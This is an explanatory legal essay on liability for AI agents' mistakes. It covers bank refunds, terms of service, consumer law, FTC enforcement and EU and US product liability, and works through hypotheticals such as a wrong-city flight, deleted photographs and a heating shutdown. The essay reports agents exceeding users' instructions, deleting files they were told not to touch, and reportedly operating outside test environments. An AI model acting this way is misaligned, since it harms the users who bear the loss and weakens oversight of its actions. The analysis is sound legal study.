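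The user loses this advantage once they approve the payment. A user who agrees to pay an airline $620 has consented to the payment even if they were wrong about where the plane was going. The UK Supreme Court took a similarly strict view of instructions in *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), where fraudsters had tricked a customer into sending £700,000 abroad. It held that a bank must carry out a customer's clear instruction and has no general duty to ask whether the payment is wise. British banks must now refund many victims of such scams, but the refund rules don't cover an honest mistake about a destination.

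British credit card users have another right under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, which makes the card company share the seller's liability for misrepresentation or breach of contract on items priced above £100 and up to £30,000. That right would help if the airline had described the destination as Maine, but if the airline did nothing wrong, the card company has no liability to share.

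### What banks, consumer advocates and regulators want

The Consumer Bankers Association acknowledges that consumers may have to pay for their AI agents' mistakes, which "could be costly". But it considers immediate changes to the law unlikely and perhaps unnecessary, and suggests private rules that would bind AI developers, sellers and banks. Banks benefit from the current reading of Regulation E, so they have a reason to favor waiting. The association also warns in its white paper that an AI agent looking for the lowest price might pay through a new system, such as one based on cryptocurrency, that lacks the protections of a card, and that the user might not notice until something went wrong.

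The National Consumer Law Center, which advocates for low-income consumers, has long argued for the opposite approach. In the debate over payment apps such as Zelle, it urged Congress and the CFPB to protect people whom fraudsters trick into paying, and to apply the error procedure to consumers' own mistakes, such as sending money to the wrong person. Those arguments were about payments between people, but they fit the Oregon ticket well. If a consumer's mistake could make a transfer "incorrect", handing over the card would no longer decide the case. Banks would reply that they can't verify such claims and would end up refunding people who had changed their minds. At an industry conference in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers, rather than banks, should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays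 When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

The CFPB could settle much of this by amending an official comment, but it does not appear to have addressed AI agents' mistakes. The Consumer Bankers Association reported in January 2026 that federal regulators had issued no specific guidance on payments by AI agents and had not indicated that they would.

Banks have started setting their own rules for AI agents. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi doesn't let outside AI agents log in to customer accounts, and that Bank of America is limiting them while it works out who is liable for the payments they authorize. Banks are also changing their terms. *Banks warn customers* (Mark, 2026), a blog post summarising a TechCrunch report, lists six large banks that have moved to limit their responsibility. Citi's terms reportedly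 allow it to treat a theft as authorized if the thief used login details that the customer's AI agent exposed.

A term like that goes further than Regulation E, since the customer gave nothing to the thief. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act also bars agreements that waive consumers' rights under it, so a bank can't enlarge the exception by contract. California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

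## Terms of service, and the limits consumer law sets on them

If neither the airline nor the bank returns the $620, the user can try to recover it from the deployer. But the deployer wrote the contract between them, and American deployers generally write their contracts so that the user bears the loss. Courts and regulators can override some of those terms, more readily in Europe than in the United States.

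### What users agree to

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users "responsible for actions" that its Dots take on their behalf. Users must also give clear instructions, set appropriate limits, review what the AI agent does and monitor their accounts. If a purchase goes wrong, they must promptly raise it with the bank or payment company. But if an American gave the AI agent a debit card, the bank may owe them nothing.

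OpenAI separately tells ChatGPT users not to enable a connected app unless they trust it and have reviewed its terms and privacy policy. If the family with the cold house had connected its thermostat this way, it would have had to read the thermostat company's terms before asking for the heating to be turned off.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for "all Actions", meaning whatever the company's model, Claude, does on their behalf in response to their input. Users also acknowledge that actions may not "operate as you intended", and agree not to rely on them without checking. That advice is sensible for written answers, but the bookkeeper can't check a deletion until the files are gone.

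These clauses leave gaps. A user could argue that an AI agent that ignores a clear instruction isn't acting on the user's behalf, and courts tend to read unclear wording against the company that wrote it. Making the user responsible also doesn't necessarily free the company from responsibility for its own carelessness. To limit that responsibility, both companies rely on other clauses that provide their services "as is", meaning without a promise that they will work properly. OpenAI adds that it doesn't guarantee that content won't be lost or altered, although "content" may cover only what passes through its service and not the files on a laptop.

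Google's terms are similar. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) analysed the terms that six AI services, including Google's Gemini, offered European consumers in November 2025. All six made users solely responsible for the services' outputs, and none promised accuracy or stable performance. None explained how users could meet this responsibility when the company controls the filters and the hidden instructions added to each request.

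### How much of a $3,000 loss is left to claim

Suppose the bookkeeper has paid $20 a month for the AI agent for a year. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside Europe, limit its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months. OpenAI would owe at most $240 of the $3,000 recovery bill, leaving the bookkeeper to pay $2,760. Anthropic counts only six months of fees, so its limit would be $120 and the bookkeeper would pay $2,880. Someone on a free plan could recover at most $100 from either company. The cap would cover the whole bill only if the subscription cost at least $250 a month at OpenAI or $500 at Anthropic.

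The bookkeeper may not get even that much. OpenAI excludes indirect and consequential damages, including damages for lost data. The bookkeeper would argue that a recovery firm's bill is a direct cost of the deletion, and OpenAI would say it counts as damages for lost data. Anthropic also excludes direct damages, as far as the law allows, so its cap matters mainly where a court won't enforce the exclusion.

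Some users also agree to an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses. OpenAI asks for one only from businesses and organisations. That might include the self-employed bookkeeper, who could then have to cover OpenAI's losses if the client sued it over the invoices. Anthropic asks every American consumer for an indemnity, which covers claims and legal fees arising from the use of Claude or from Claude's actions. If Claude had been running the heating in the cold house and the neighbour sued Anthropic for $12,000, Anthropic could ask the family to pay. There is no limit on what the family could owe, because the cap applies only to Anthropic's liability to them.

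The neighbour never accepted any terms, so the caps don't reduce the neighbour's own claim.

OpenAI also requires users to settle disputes through arbitration, a private alternative to court, unless they opt out within 30 days of creating an account. Users can still go to a small claims court, and most states' small claims courts accept claims of $620 or $3,000. But users give up the right to sue as a group, which matters most when a fault costs many people a little money. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), customers complained of a $30.22 charge, about what Fowler's AI agent spent on eggs. The Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode a California rule against many waivers of group lawsuits. Anthropic's consumer terms have no arbitration clause, but they require users to sue in San Francisco, which would cost most Americans more than the claim is worth.

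### From the model developer to the deployer

A deployer that builds its product on another company's model has accepted similar terms itself. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the business customer responsible for deciding whether the model's outputs suit its product and when a human should review them. They cap Anthropic's liability at 12 months of fees and exclude liability for lost data, even if the claim is for negligence or a defective product. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement had a similar cap, but the cap did not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

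A hypothetical small deployer pays a model developer $40,000 a year. A fault in the model causes the deployer's AI agent to delete the files of 100 customers, who lose $3,000 each. If the deployer charges each customer $20 a month and has copied OpenAI's consumer cap, it owes them at most $24,000 of the $300,000, and they bear the other $276,000. But if a court refuses to enforce that cap, the deployer could owe the full $300,000 and recover at most $40,000 from the developer. Consumer law can therefore shift a loss from users to a deployer without shifting it to the developer whose model failed.

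The indemnities also work against the deployer. Both developers promise to cover claims that their services infringe intellectual property, but neither promises to cover damage from a burst pipe. The deployer must cover claims against OpenAI that relate to the deployer's application, without any cap. If the neighbour sued OpenAI, the deployer would have to pay any damages. Anthropic requires less, mainly cover for misuse and for claims related to inputs, but the family's instruction to turn everything off is an input, so the neighbour's claim could still be covered by that indemnity.

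### When an American court can refuse to enforce a term

Courts can refuse to enforce a contract term that is unconscionable. Under California law, which governs both companies' American consumer terms, the user has to show some procedural and some substantive unconscionability. Procedural unconscionability is unfairness in how the contract was made, such as unequal bargaining power or terms hidden from the weaker party. Substantive unconscionability means the term itself is unreasonably harsh or one-sided. If the term is very harsh, the user needs less proof of an unfair process.

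The user can easily show unequal bargaining power, because nobody negotiates these contracts. Surprise is harder to show. Anthropic, for example, prints its liability limits in capital letters and says it does so to make sure users see them.

A court also might not find the caps harsh enough to be unconscionable. Low caps are common in consumer software, and a company that charges $20 a month can reasonably say it isn't insuring everything on a customer's laptop. The user can reply that these terms require supervision a layperson can't provide. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that disclaimers placing all responsibility on users may be open to challenge as unconscionable. Anthropic's consumer indemnity looks the most vulnerable, since it could make a $20-a-month subscriber pay $12,000, plus Anthropic's legal fees, for something Anthropic's model did.

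Courts also generally refuse to enforce terms that excuse a company's fraud or deliberate harm, and they often reject terms that excuse gross negligence, which is an extreme lack of care. A seller's terms cannot remove the buyer's right under UETA to cancel certain mistaken orders.

Even if a court refuses to enforce the cap, the bookkeeper must still prove that the deployer broke a promise, was negligent or violated a statute.

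State consumer protection statutes are often the most practical basis for such a claim. Every state prohibits deceptive business practices, and many also prohibit unfair ones. A consumer usually has to show that a prohibited practice caused them a loss. Some statutes make the company pay a successful consumer's legal fees, and Massachusetts doubles or triples damages for knowing or wilful violations, so a $3,000 claim can be worth a lawyer's time.

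California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act bars companies from misrepresenting what their services can do and from putting unconscionable terms in consumer contracts. Consumers can't waive its protections. It covers only goods and services bought for personal or household use, so it is much more likely to apply to a claim over the family photographs than to one over the client's invoices. Courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a good or a service under the Act.

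### Advertising and the FTC Act

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions.

OpenAI's slogan for Operator, "simply describe the task", seems inconsistent with the oversight that its terms for Dots now require, but it isn't obviously deceptive. It describes how easy the product is to use, and most people know that software makes mistakes. A specific promise, such as an advertisement stating that an AI agent always asks before it buys, would support a much stronger case.

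A company can't necessarily fix a misleading advertisement with its terms of service. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI companies that steer their systems toward goals they don't disclose. Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, reports that the FTC wrote that disclosures must be prominent enough to change what consumers expect, and that companies can't bury them in terms of service. The proposal is more lenient about errors caused by technical limitations, so it applies more clearly to a deployer whose AI agent picked the Oregon flight for a secret commission than to one whose model confused two cities.

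Unfairness has a different test, which Congress wrote into the statute. The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury. Suppose a deployer lets its AI agent empty the trash without warning. The deployer would argue that the bookkeeper could have kept a backup. The FTC could answer that ordinary users don't expect to lose their photographs when they ask an agent to free up space, and that one more confirmation prompt would be only a minor inconvenience.

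Consumers can't sue under section 5, because only the FTC can enforce it. The FTC also has trouble getting consumers' money back, because the Supreme Court stopped it from going directly to federal court for refunds in section 5 cases in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), and the remaining routes are slower and narrower. The FTC could therefore win a case and make the deployer add a prompt, while the bookkeeper still pays the $3,000.

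### What the FTC's chairman has said and done

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, has taken a narrow view of section 5. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from a settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that Ferguson argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial and unavoidable injury, and that the FTC shouldn't punish a developer because other people could misuse a general-purpose tool. In 2025, under Ferguson, the FTC set the order aside because the original case had not met the requirements of section 5.

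At a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, Ferguson sounded much tougher on AI companies. He criticised "anthropomorphizing" AI agents, or talking about them as if they were people, as an attempt to shield companies from liability for outcomes they had caused. When someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, he said, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He also said it was too early for new laws and that the FTC should enforce the ones it has.

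These positions conflict less than they seem to. Ferguson objected in the Rytr case that the FTC had penalised a company for what its customers might do, without proof of injury. A deleted folder is an injury that has already happened. Still, his remark about tools doesn't settle who pays. In the Portland case, the user told the tool what to do, so a deployer could quote Ferguson in its own defence. He also assumed that the tool did what it was told.

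Zweifel-Keegan also argues that another of Ferguson's comments, "audit trails tell the real story", creates a de facto federal standard for keeping logs. That gives too much weight to a remark at a conference. The remark may well lead companies to keep better logs, but it doesn't bind them, and the FTC would still have to prove every element of deception or unfairness.

The FTC has also reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It reportedly covers safety controls on AI agents, the handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments. It seems to be more about security than mistaken purchases, and an investigation is not a finding that anyone broke the law. For now, the binding law is section 5. The decision on Rytr released one company from an order, while Ferguson's remarks and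 the July proposal only indicate how the FTC intends to use its powers.

### Unfair terms in Europe and Britain

OpenAI accepts more liability to European consumers than to American ones. Its terms for Dots still make Europeans responsible for what their AI agents do. But in its *Europe Terms of Use*, OpenAI promises reasonable skill and care, and accepts responsibility for losses that its breach of the terms causes or that were reasonably foreseeable. Under these terms, the fee-based cap on liability applies only to business use, so a bookkeeper in Dublin might recover the full cost of rescuing the photographs but only $240 for the invoices. Someone would have to divide the recovery firm's single bill between the two.

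European law gives companies good reason to write such terms. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a term that the consumer had no chance to negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term doesn't bind the consumer. The directive lists terms that may be unfair, including those that inappropriately limit consumers' rights when a company performs badly.

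Pandit and colleagues conclude that several common terms may be unfair on this test, including those that place all liability on users and offer no assurance of quality. Their firmest conclusion is about the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose terms applied only Chinese law to European consumers. The conclusion about liability is less certain, because a court would look at each company's terms as a whole, and OpenAI's European terms are more generous than the study's summary suggests.

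Britain has a similar test in the Consumer Rights Act 2015. *AI shopping agents*, a guide by the law firm CMS, warns that a blanket exclusion of liability to consumers would be unfair and unenforceable. A cap is harder to judge. In the British version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the company accepts responsibility for foreseeable losses but limits the total to six months of fees or £100, whichever is greater. The limit doesn't apply to rights that the law doesn't allow the company to restrict, such as a paying subscriber's right to a service of satisfactory quality. British law also requires consumer terms to be transparent, and a layperson could hardly work out from these terms what they would receive for a deleted folder.

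### What a digital service must do

EU contract law gives advertising more weight than the companies' American terms do. Under the EU's 2019 directive on digital content and services, a service must match its contract and also perform as consumers can reasonably expect, taking into account the company's public statements and advertising. An "as is" clause doesn't remove this obligation. A company can supply a service that falls short of those expectations only if it specifically told the consumer about the shortfall and the consumer separately agreed to it. The directive also covers many services that consumers pay for with personal data instead of money.

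But its remedies deal better with a faulty service than with the damage that service causes. The consumer can ask the company to fix the problem, reduce the price or end the contract, so the bookkeeper might get back a few months of subscription fees. National law determines whether the company must also pay the $3,000.

Britain's Consumer Rights Act has a rule that fits the deleted files better. If digital content damages a consumer's device or other digital content in a way that reasonable care would have prevented, the supplier must repair the damage or pay compensation. The bookkeeper could use this rule for the photographs if they bought the AI agent mainly for personal use. A court would first have to decide whether an AI agent is digital content or a service, and whether the rule covers photographs that someone took themselves.

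### Cancelling the purchase within 14 days

In the EU and the UK, consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. This is the simplest remedy for many of an AI agent's mistakes. If the agent buys the wrong shirt, nobody has to decide whose error it was or whether the instruction was clear. The buyer sends the shirt back, perhaps paying the postage, and the seller refunds the price.

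The right doesn't cover the Oregon ticket, because passenger transport is excluded. Hotel rooms and rental cars booked for particular dates are excluded too, so a guest whose AI agent booked a room in Oregon would have to rely on the hotel's own cancellation policy. Fowler's eggs would probably be excluded as goods that spoil quickly. OpenAI also offers a 14-day cancellation right on its own subscriptions, but this refunds only part of the subscription fee, not the cost of anything the AI agent bought.

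A less familiar European rule, which does cover airline tickets, requires online sellers to make sure that consumers explicitly acknowledge an obligation to pay before placing an order, usually with a button labelled "Buy now" or something similar. If the seller doesn't, the consumer isn't bound. If an AI agent clicks the button, the dispute is over whether the software's act counts as the user's, as it is with UETA's confirmation screens.

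CMS considers the British version of these rules a poor fit for AI agents that buy without final approval, and suggests that giving the required information to the agent might be enough. That would be convenient for sellers, but it would weaken a protection designed to make a person stop and look.

### Misleading practices in Britain

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 prohibits misleading commercial practices in Britain, and defines commercial practices broadly enough to cover how a deployer designs its AI agent. In CMS's reading, a deployer can break the rules if its agent misreads a seller's information or the consumer's instruction, and this leads the average consumer to buy something they otherwise wouldn't have.

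An approval screen that showed only "Portland" for a flight to Oregon would fit that description well, because the deployer's screen left out the fact that would have changed the user's decision. The rule fits less well if the AI agent bought the ticket without asking, because the user then made no decision after the misunderstanding. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking these rules. It can also require them to compensate consumers, which would put the $620 loss on the deployer and let the airline keep the fare.

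## Product liability: when the agent itself is defective

A company's terms of service matter much less if its AI agent counts as a defective product. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for certain kinds of harm caused by a defect in its product, even if the manufacturer took every reasonable precaution. The claimant doesn't need a contract with the manufacturer, so third parties such as the neighbour below the cold house can also bring a claim.

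In both Europe and the United States, product liability compensates people for injuries and damaged property but not for purely financial losses. The European Union now also covers damage to private data.

### The new European directive

The EU's first product liability directive dates from 1985, and lawyers long disagreed about whether it covered software. Its replacement, Directive 2024/2853 on *Liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024), covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. In May 2026, the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) corrected the published date from December 9.

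Member states must turn the directive into national law by December 9, and many will be late. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer, and twelve other countries had drafts. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany passed its new act in October, but Austria still had no government bill on December 4, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill in November that would take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).

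A consumer in a country that misses the deadline can't enforce the directive directly against a company. Judges there must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording allows. The consumer may also have a claim against the state for the delay.

The old rules still apply to products that reached the market earlier, such as OpenAI's Dots, which were already available in November. But a substantial modification, which can be a software update, turns an old product into a new one. To count as one, unless product safety rules set a different test, the update must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and must create or increase a danger. Giving a chatbot the power to delete files would probably qualify, but a routine bug fix would not.

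The directive doesn't bind Britain. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as goods or electricity, so it is unclear whether the Act covers software sold on its own. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, began a review of the Act in 2025.

### Who counts as the manufacturer

Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on the user's laptop or a company's servers. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. The manufacturer is whoever develops the product or puts their own name on it, so a deployer that sells an AI agent under its own brand is a manufacturer even if it wrote little of the code.

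The model developer is usually the manufacturer of a component. An injured person can claim against it if the model was defective and made the AI agent defective. The deployer is liable for the same damage because it chose to build the model into its product. The injured person can demand the full amount from either company and leave them to settle who ultimately pays. If the deployer used a free model that someone developed outside any business, only the deployer is liable.

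A model developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the deployer's design or from instructions the deployer gave the developer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

It is harder to say whether the maker of the thermostat in the cold house is liable. A voice assistant that controls other products, an example in the directive's preamble, can count as a component of a product it controls, but only if that product's manufacturer supplied it or agreed to the connection. A thermostat maker that advertises an AI agent as part of its heating system is therefore liable for the agent's defects. Merely making it technically possible for other companies' software to connect does not make the maker liable for defects in that software, although its own thermostat might be defective if it lacks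 frost protection.

### What counts as a defect in Europe

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. An AI agent that never finds a cheap flight isn't defective in this sense, because the test is about safety rather than usefulness.

Courts consider all the circumstances, including how the company presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it and what other products it will work with. Several of these factors help a layperson. A company that advertises an agent as needing only a description of the task has invited short instructions. Foreseeable use also includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse in concentration. Typing one vague sentence is hardly misuse, since most people use AI agents that way.

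A company can't make a defective product safe by listing everything that could go wrong. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm.

One protection for the company is that releasing a better version doesn't in itself prove that the earlier one was defective. If a deployer adds an undo period a month after the bookkeeper loses the photographs, the bookkeeper still has to show that the public could have expected one before it was added.

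### How a European claimant proves the case

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. This would be hard for someone who knows only that an AI agent emptied the trash. The directive therefore requires the company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. For an AI agent, this might include the log of its actions, complaints from other users and tests of how it handles vague instructions. Courts must keep disclosure proportionate and protect trade secrets, and they can require the company to present its evidence in an understandable form.

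How much this helps will vary by country. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Denmark's draft law allows courts to order companies to create new documents from existing information. Finland's draft doesn't, and it also rules out fines for companies that refuse to comply.

If a company fails to disclose evidence, its product is presumed defective. The same presumption applies if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The preamble gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes. An AI agent that deletes a folder after the user told it not to touch that folder comes close to this. The bookkeeper's agent is a less obvious case, because deleting large folders does free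 up space.

Another presumption may prove more valuable in disputes over AI. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or the causal link, the claimant only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works, or even why its workings make the case hard to prove. The company can still rebut the presumption. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording less demanding than "excessive difficulties", which might conflict with the directive.

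Most of the company's defences fit AI agents poorly. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product left its hands, but not if the defect lies in software it still controls. It can also raise the "development risk" defence, which is that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. Finland doesn't allow this defence, and elsewhere it looks weak for the bookkeeper's loss because researchers have already measured how often AI agents guess when an instruction is vague.

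A company can't use a contract to limit or exclude its liability to the injured person under the directive. For example, a clause that caps damages at 12 months of subscription fees has no effect on a valid claim.

### Whether American law treats software as a product

American product liability is mostly state law and has no equivalent of the directive's definition. Many courts consult the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a 1998 summary by the American Law Institute. It defines a product mainly as tangible personal property sold for use or consumption, but includes other things if people buy and use them in a similar way.

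Judges have long refused to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms, and the Ninth Circuit rejected their product liability claim against the publisher. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another federal appeals court held that an algorithm for assessing the risk of releasing defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey's statute. But other judges have accepted product liability claims about apps. In a 2023 ruling on social media and teenagers, a federal judge in California considered separately whether each feature resembled a tangible product.

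The leading decision on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to fictional characters. She alleged, among other things, that the app did not properly check users' ages. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case. The judge held that the app was a product where the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas and expressions in the conversations.

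The claim against Google also survived. Garcia alleged that Google had helped build the underlying model and integrate it into the app, and the judge accepted that Google could be liable as a component manufacturer. At that stage, though, the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

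*Garcia* should help people who suffer losses from AI agents, because an agent that deletes a folder has done more than express an idea. The complaint is about a missing safeguard rather than anything the agent wrote. A false statement by an agent, such as "Your flight to Maine is booked," is more like the contents of the mushroom book.

Other families have brought similar claims. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself alleged that ChatGPT was defectively designed and lacked adequate warnings. A ruling for them would strengthen the argument that a language model can be a product. But because the case concerns a death, the ruling might not help someone who lost only money, such as the price of an unwanted plane ticket.

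### The search for a safer design

An American claimant who persuades the court that an AI agent is a product must then prove a defect. Most claims will allege a defective design. Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Courts in some states also consider whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. California law is more favorable to claimants than the Restatement. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that once a claimant shows the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

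One alternative design is a confirmation step. The deployer could require the user's approval before an AI agent empties the trash, which would take the user a few seconds. Yan's participants approved many unwanted actions, but they stopped more than half. This would help answer a deployer who argued that people approve almost anything, because an alternative design only has to reduce the risk. Prompts before only a few irreversible actions would probably work better than prompts before everything.

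An undo period doesn't depend on anyone paying attention at the right moment. Railway already delayed deletions made through its website, which is good evidence that it could practically have done the same for commands from programs. An undo period is less suitable for the bookkeeper's laptop, because files kept for recovery still take up space, and the bookkeeper had asked for more space. The deployer could hold the files online for a few weeks, but storage costs money and some users wouldn't want their private photographs copied to a company's servers.

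In the cold-house case, narrower permissions are the easiest alternative to defend. The deployer could prevent the AI agent from setting the heating below, say, 10°C without specific approval. The limit would cost the deployer almost nothing, interfere with few legitimate requests and work even if the model fails to account for the pipes. A family that wanted the boiler off, perhaps because a plumber had drained the system, could still approve that.

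Claimants usually need an expert witness to show that an alternative would have worked. Hiring an engineer can cost far more than the $3,000 at stake in the bookkeeper's case. This is one reason most product liability lawsuits involve serious injuries.

### Warnings and foreseeable misuse

A product can also be defective because it lacks reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable danger. A deployer's terms of service may contain them, but people rarely read the terms when they ask an agent to do something like clear space on a laptop. A warning shown just before the agent acts is more useful, and is almost the same as a confirmation step.

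The claimant must also show that a better warning would have prevented the loss, although some states presume that people follow adequate warnings. According to the Restatement, a warning doesn't replace a safer design that the manufacturer could reasonably have provided. A deployer therefore can't defend a dangerous default just by mentioning it on a help page.

Manufacturers must expect ordinary users to be careless at times. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a driver in Florida was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car drove through an intersection and hit two people beside a parked vehicle, killing one. Tesla blamed the driver. In August 2025 a federal jury put most of the blame on him but found that Tesla's design and warnings had contributed to the crash. It ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive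 damages.

The case shows that a jury may hold a company responsible for a user's overconfidence in its automation, particularly when a bystander is harmed. The neighbour below the cold house is a bystander like the people beside the road, although the harm is $12,000 in ceiling damage rather than a death. How courts divide the blame is also a question of negligence law.

### The economic loss rule

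Most claims over AI agents fail under American product liability because a claimant generally can't use tort law to recover pure economic loss from the manufacturer of a defective product. This economic loss rule applies to claims of negligence as well as strict liability.

In the leading case, *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the turbines of four oil tankers malfunctioned and damaged only themselves. The companies operating the ships sued for repair costs and lost income, but the Supreme Court held that these losses were matters for contract law. State courts didn't have to follow the decision because it was a maritime case, but most apply a similar rule.

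Under this rule, the owner's claim depends on what the product damaged. If a faulty washing machine simply stops working, the owner must rely on the warranty, but if it floods the kitchen, the owner can claim in tort for the floor, which is "other property", and for any financial loss caused by that damage.

Courts give two main reasons for the rule. The first is that buyers and sellers can decide in their contract who bears the risk of a disappointing product. A buyer can pay more for a stronger warranty or less for a product sold as is, and tort liability would override that bargain. The second is that financial losses spread much further than physical ones. An AI agent that wrongly cancels a wedding venue could cost the caterer, the band, the florist and dozens of guests money, and the company would have no way to estimate its liability in advance.

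The first reason is unconvincing for an ordinary user of an AI agent. An airline can bargain with an engine maker, but the bookkeeper could only tap "accept". The rule then leaves the bookkeeper with a contract that excludes damages for lost data and limits everything else to a few hundred dollars. The second reason is more convincing, especially for claims by strangers, but a user who wants back the price of one wrong ticket isn't asking for unlimited liability. Some states make exceptions for fraud or a special relationship, though few of these would apply to a standard subscription.

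The rule excludes so many cases because AI agents mainly handle money, bookings, messages and files. Only an agent connected to a physical device is likely to damage physical property, such as a carpet.

It is uncertain whether lost files count as other property. In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), a federal appeals court held that AOL's insurer didn't have to defend AOL against customers' complaints that a new version of its software had damaged their data and other programs. The policy covered damage to tangible property, and the court held that data isn't tangible. But in *Thyroff v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance* (2007), New York's highest court allowed a claim for wrongfully taking control of someone's electronic records, treating them like paper ones. Neither case was about product liability, so a judge deciding whether photographs on a laptop are other property could draw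 on either.

### Whether the defect is in the model or the product around it

A claimant who has suffered the right kind of loss must then decide whom to sue. Under the American Restatement, the maker of a component is liable if the component itself was defective. The maker of a sound component can also be liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product and the integration created the defect. Garcia alleged roughly this against Google. Selling a general-purpose part to a company that uses it badly isn't enough.

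Comparing products built on the same model can help locate the defect. If the model ignores explicit limits in every program that runs it, the defect is probably in the model. If it causes losses mainly in one deployer's product, the defect is more likely in that product's tools and permissions. Ji and colleagues compared one model in two programs, and their results suggest that how readily a model asks questions can depend heavily on the deployer's choices.

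The model developer can argue that it didn't know its model would control a heating system. It sold a component that could answer questions, write code and do much else, and the deployer chose to connect it to a boiler. That's a strong defence in the case of the cold house, where a simple temperature limit in the deployer's program would have prevented the damage. The defence would be weaker if the developer had advertised the model as ready to run people's homes, or had known from testing that the model turned off essential equipment and had warned nobody.

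The deployer can also fairly answer that it can't inspect how the model reaches its decisions or retrain it, and that the developer may replace the model with a new version that behaves differently. If an agent that used to ask about heating stops asking after such a change, the deployer's product has become more dangerous without any decision by the deployer. Under the European directive, this doesn't excuse the deployer, but it gives an injured person a better case against the developer.

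When both companies could have taken sensible precautions, a European claimant can avoid the problem by suing both. An American claimant can also sue both, but in many states each defendant pays only its own share, so the claimant has to prove the case against each of them.

### Whether an occasional misreading is a defect

Every AI agent misreads some instructions. Suppose an agent misreads one in 10,000, and its users give it 10 million tasks a day. It will make 1,000 mistakes a day, although a given user may never see one. It's hard to say whether this product is defective.

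The company can argue that anyone or anything that follows ordinary-language instructions will sometimes misunderstand them. A human assistant might also book a flight to the wrong Portland, and an AI agent that makes the mistake less often is an improvement. If every error proved a defect, the company would in effect be insuring users against all errors, and a cautious company might withdraw an agent that was safer than the alternatives. Claimants must also normally identify a better design, and nobody knows how to build a language model that never misunderstands instructions.

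The claimant could answer with the law on manufacturing defects. If one bottle in a million leaves the factory with a crack and explodes, the manufacturer is liable even if its quality control was excellent. On this view, the run that deleted the photographs was defective in the same way as the cracked bottle, because the company intended the agent to free up space without destroying anything valuable.

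An agent's misreading of an instruction is hard to classify as a manufacturing defect. A cracked bottle differs from the manufacturer's design, but an agent that deletes a user's photographs by mistake is probably running the same software as everyone else's, and some randomness is part of how language models produce text. American courts are therefore likely to treat a misreading as a question of design, which means weighing the risk against the cost of a safer alternative.

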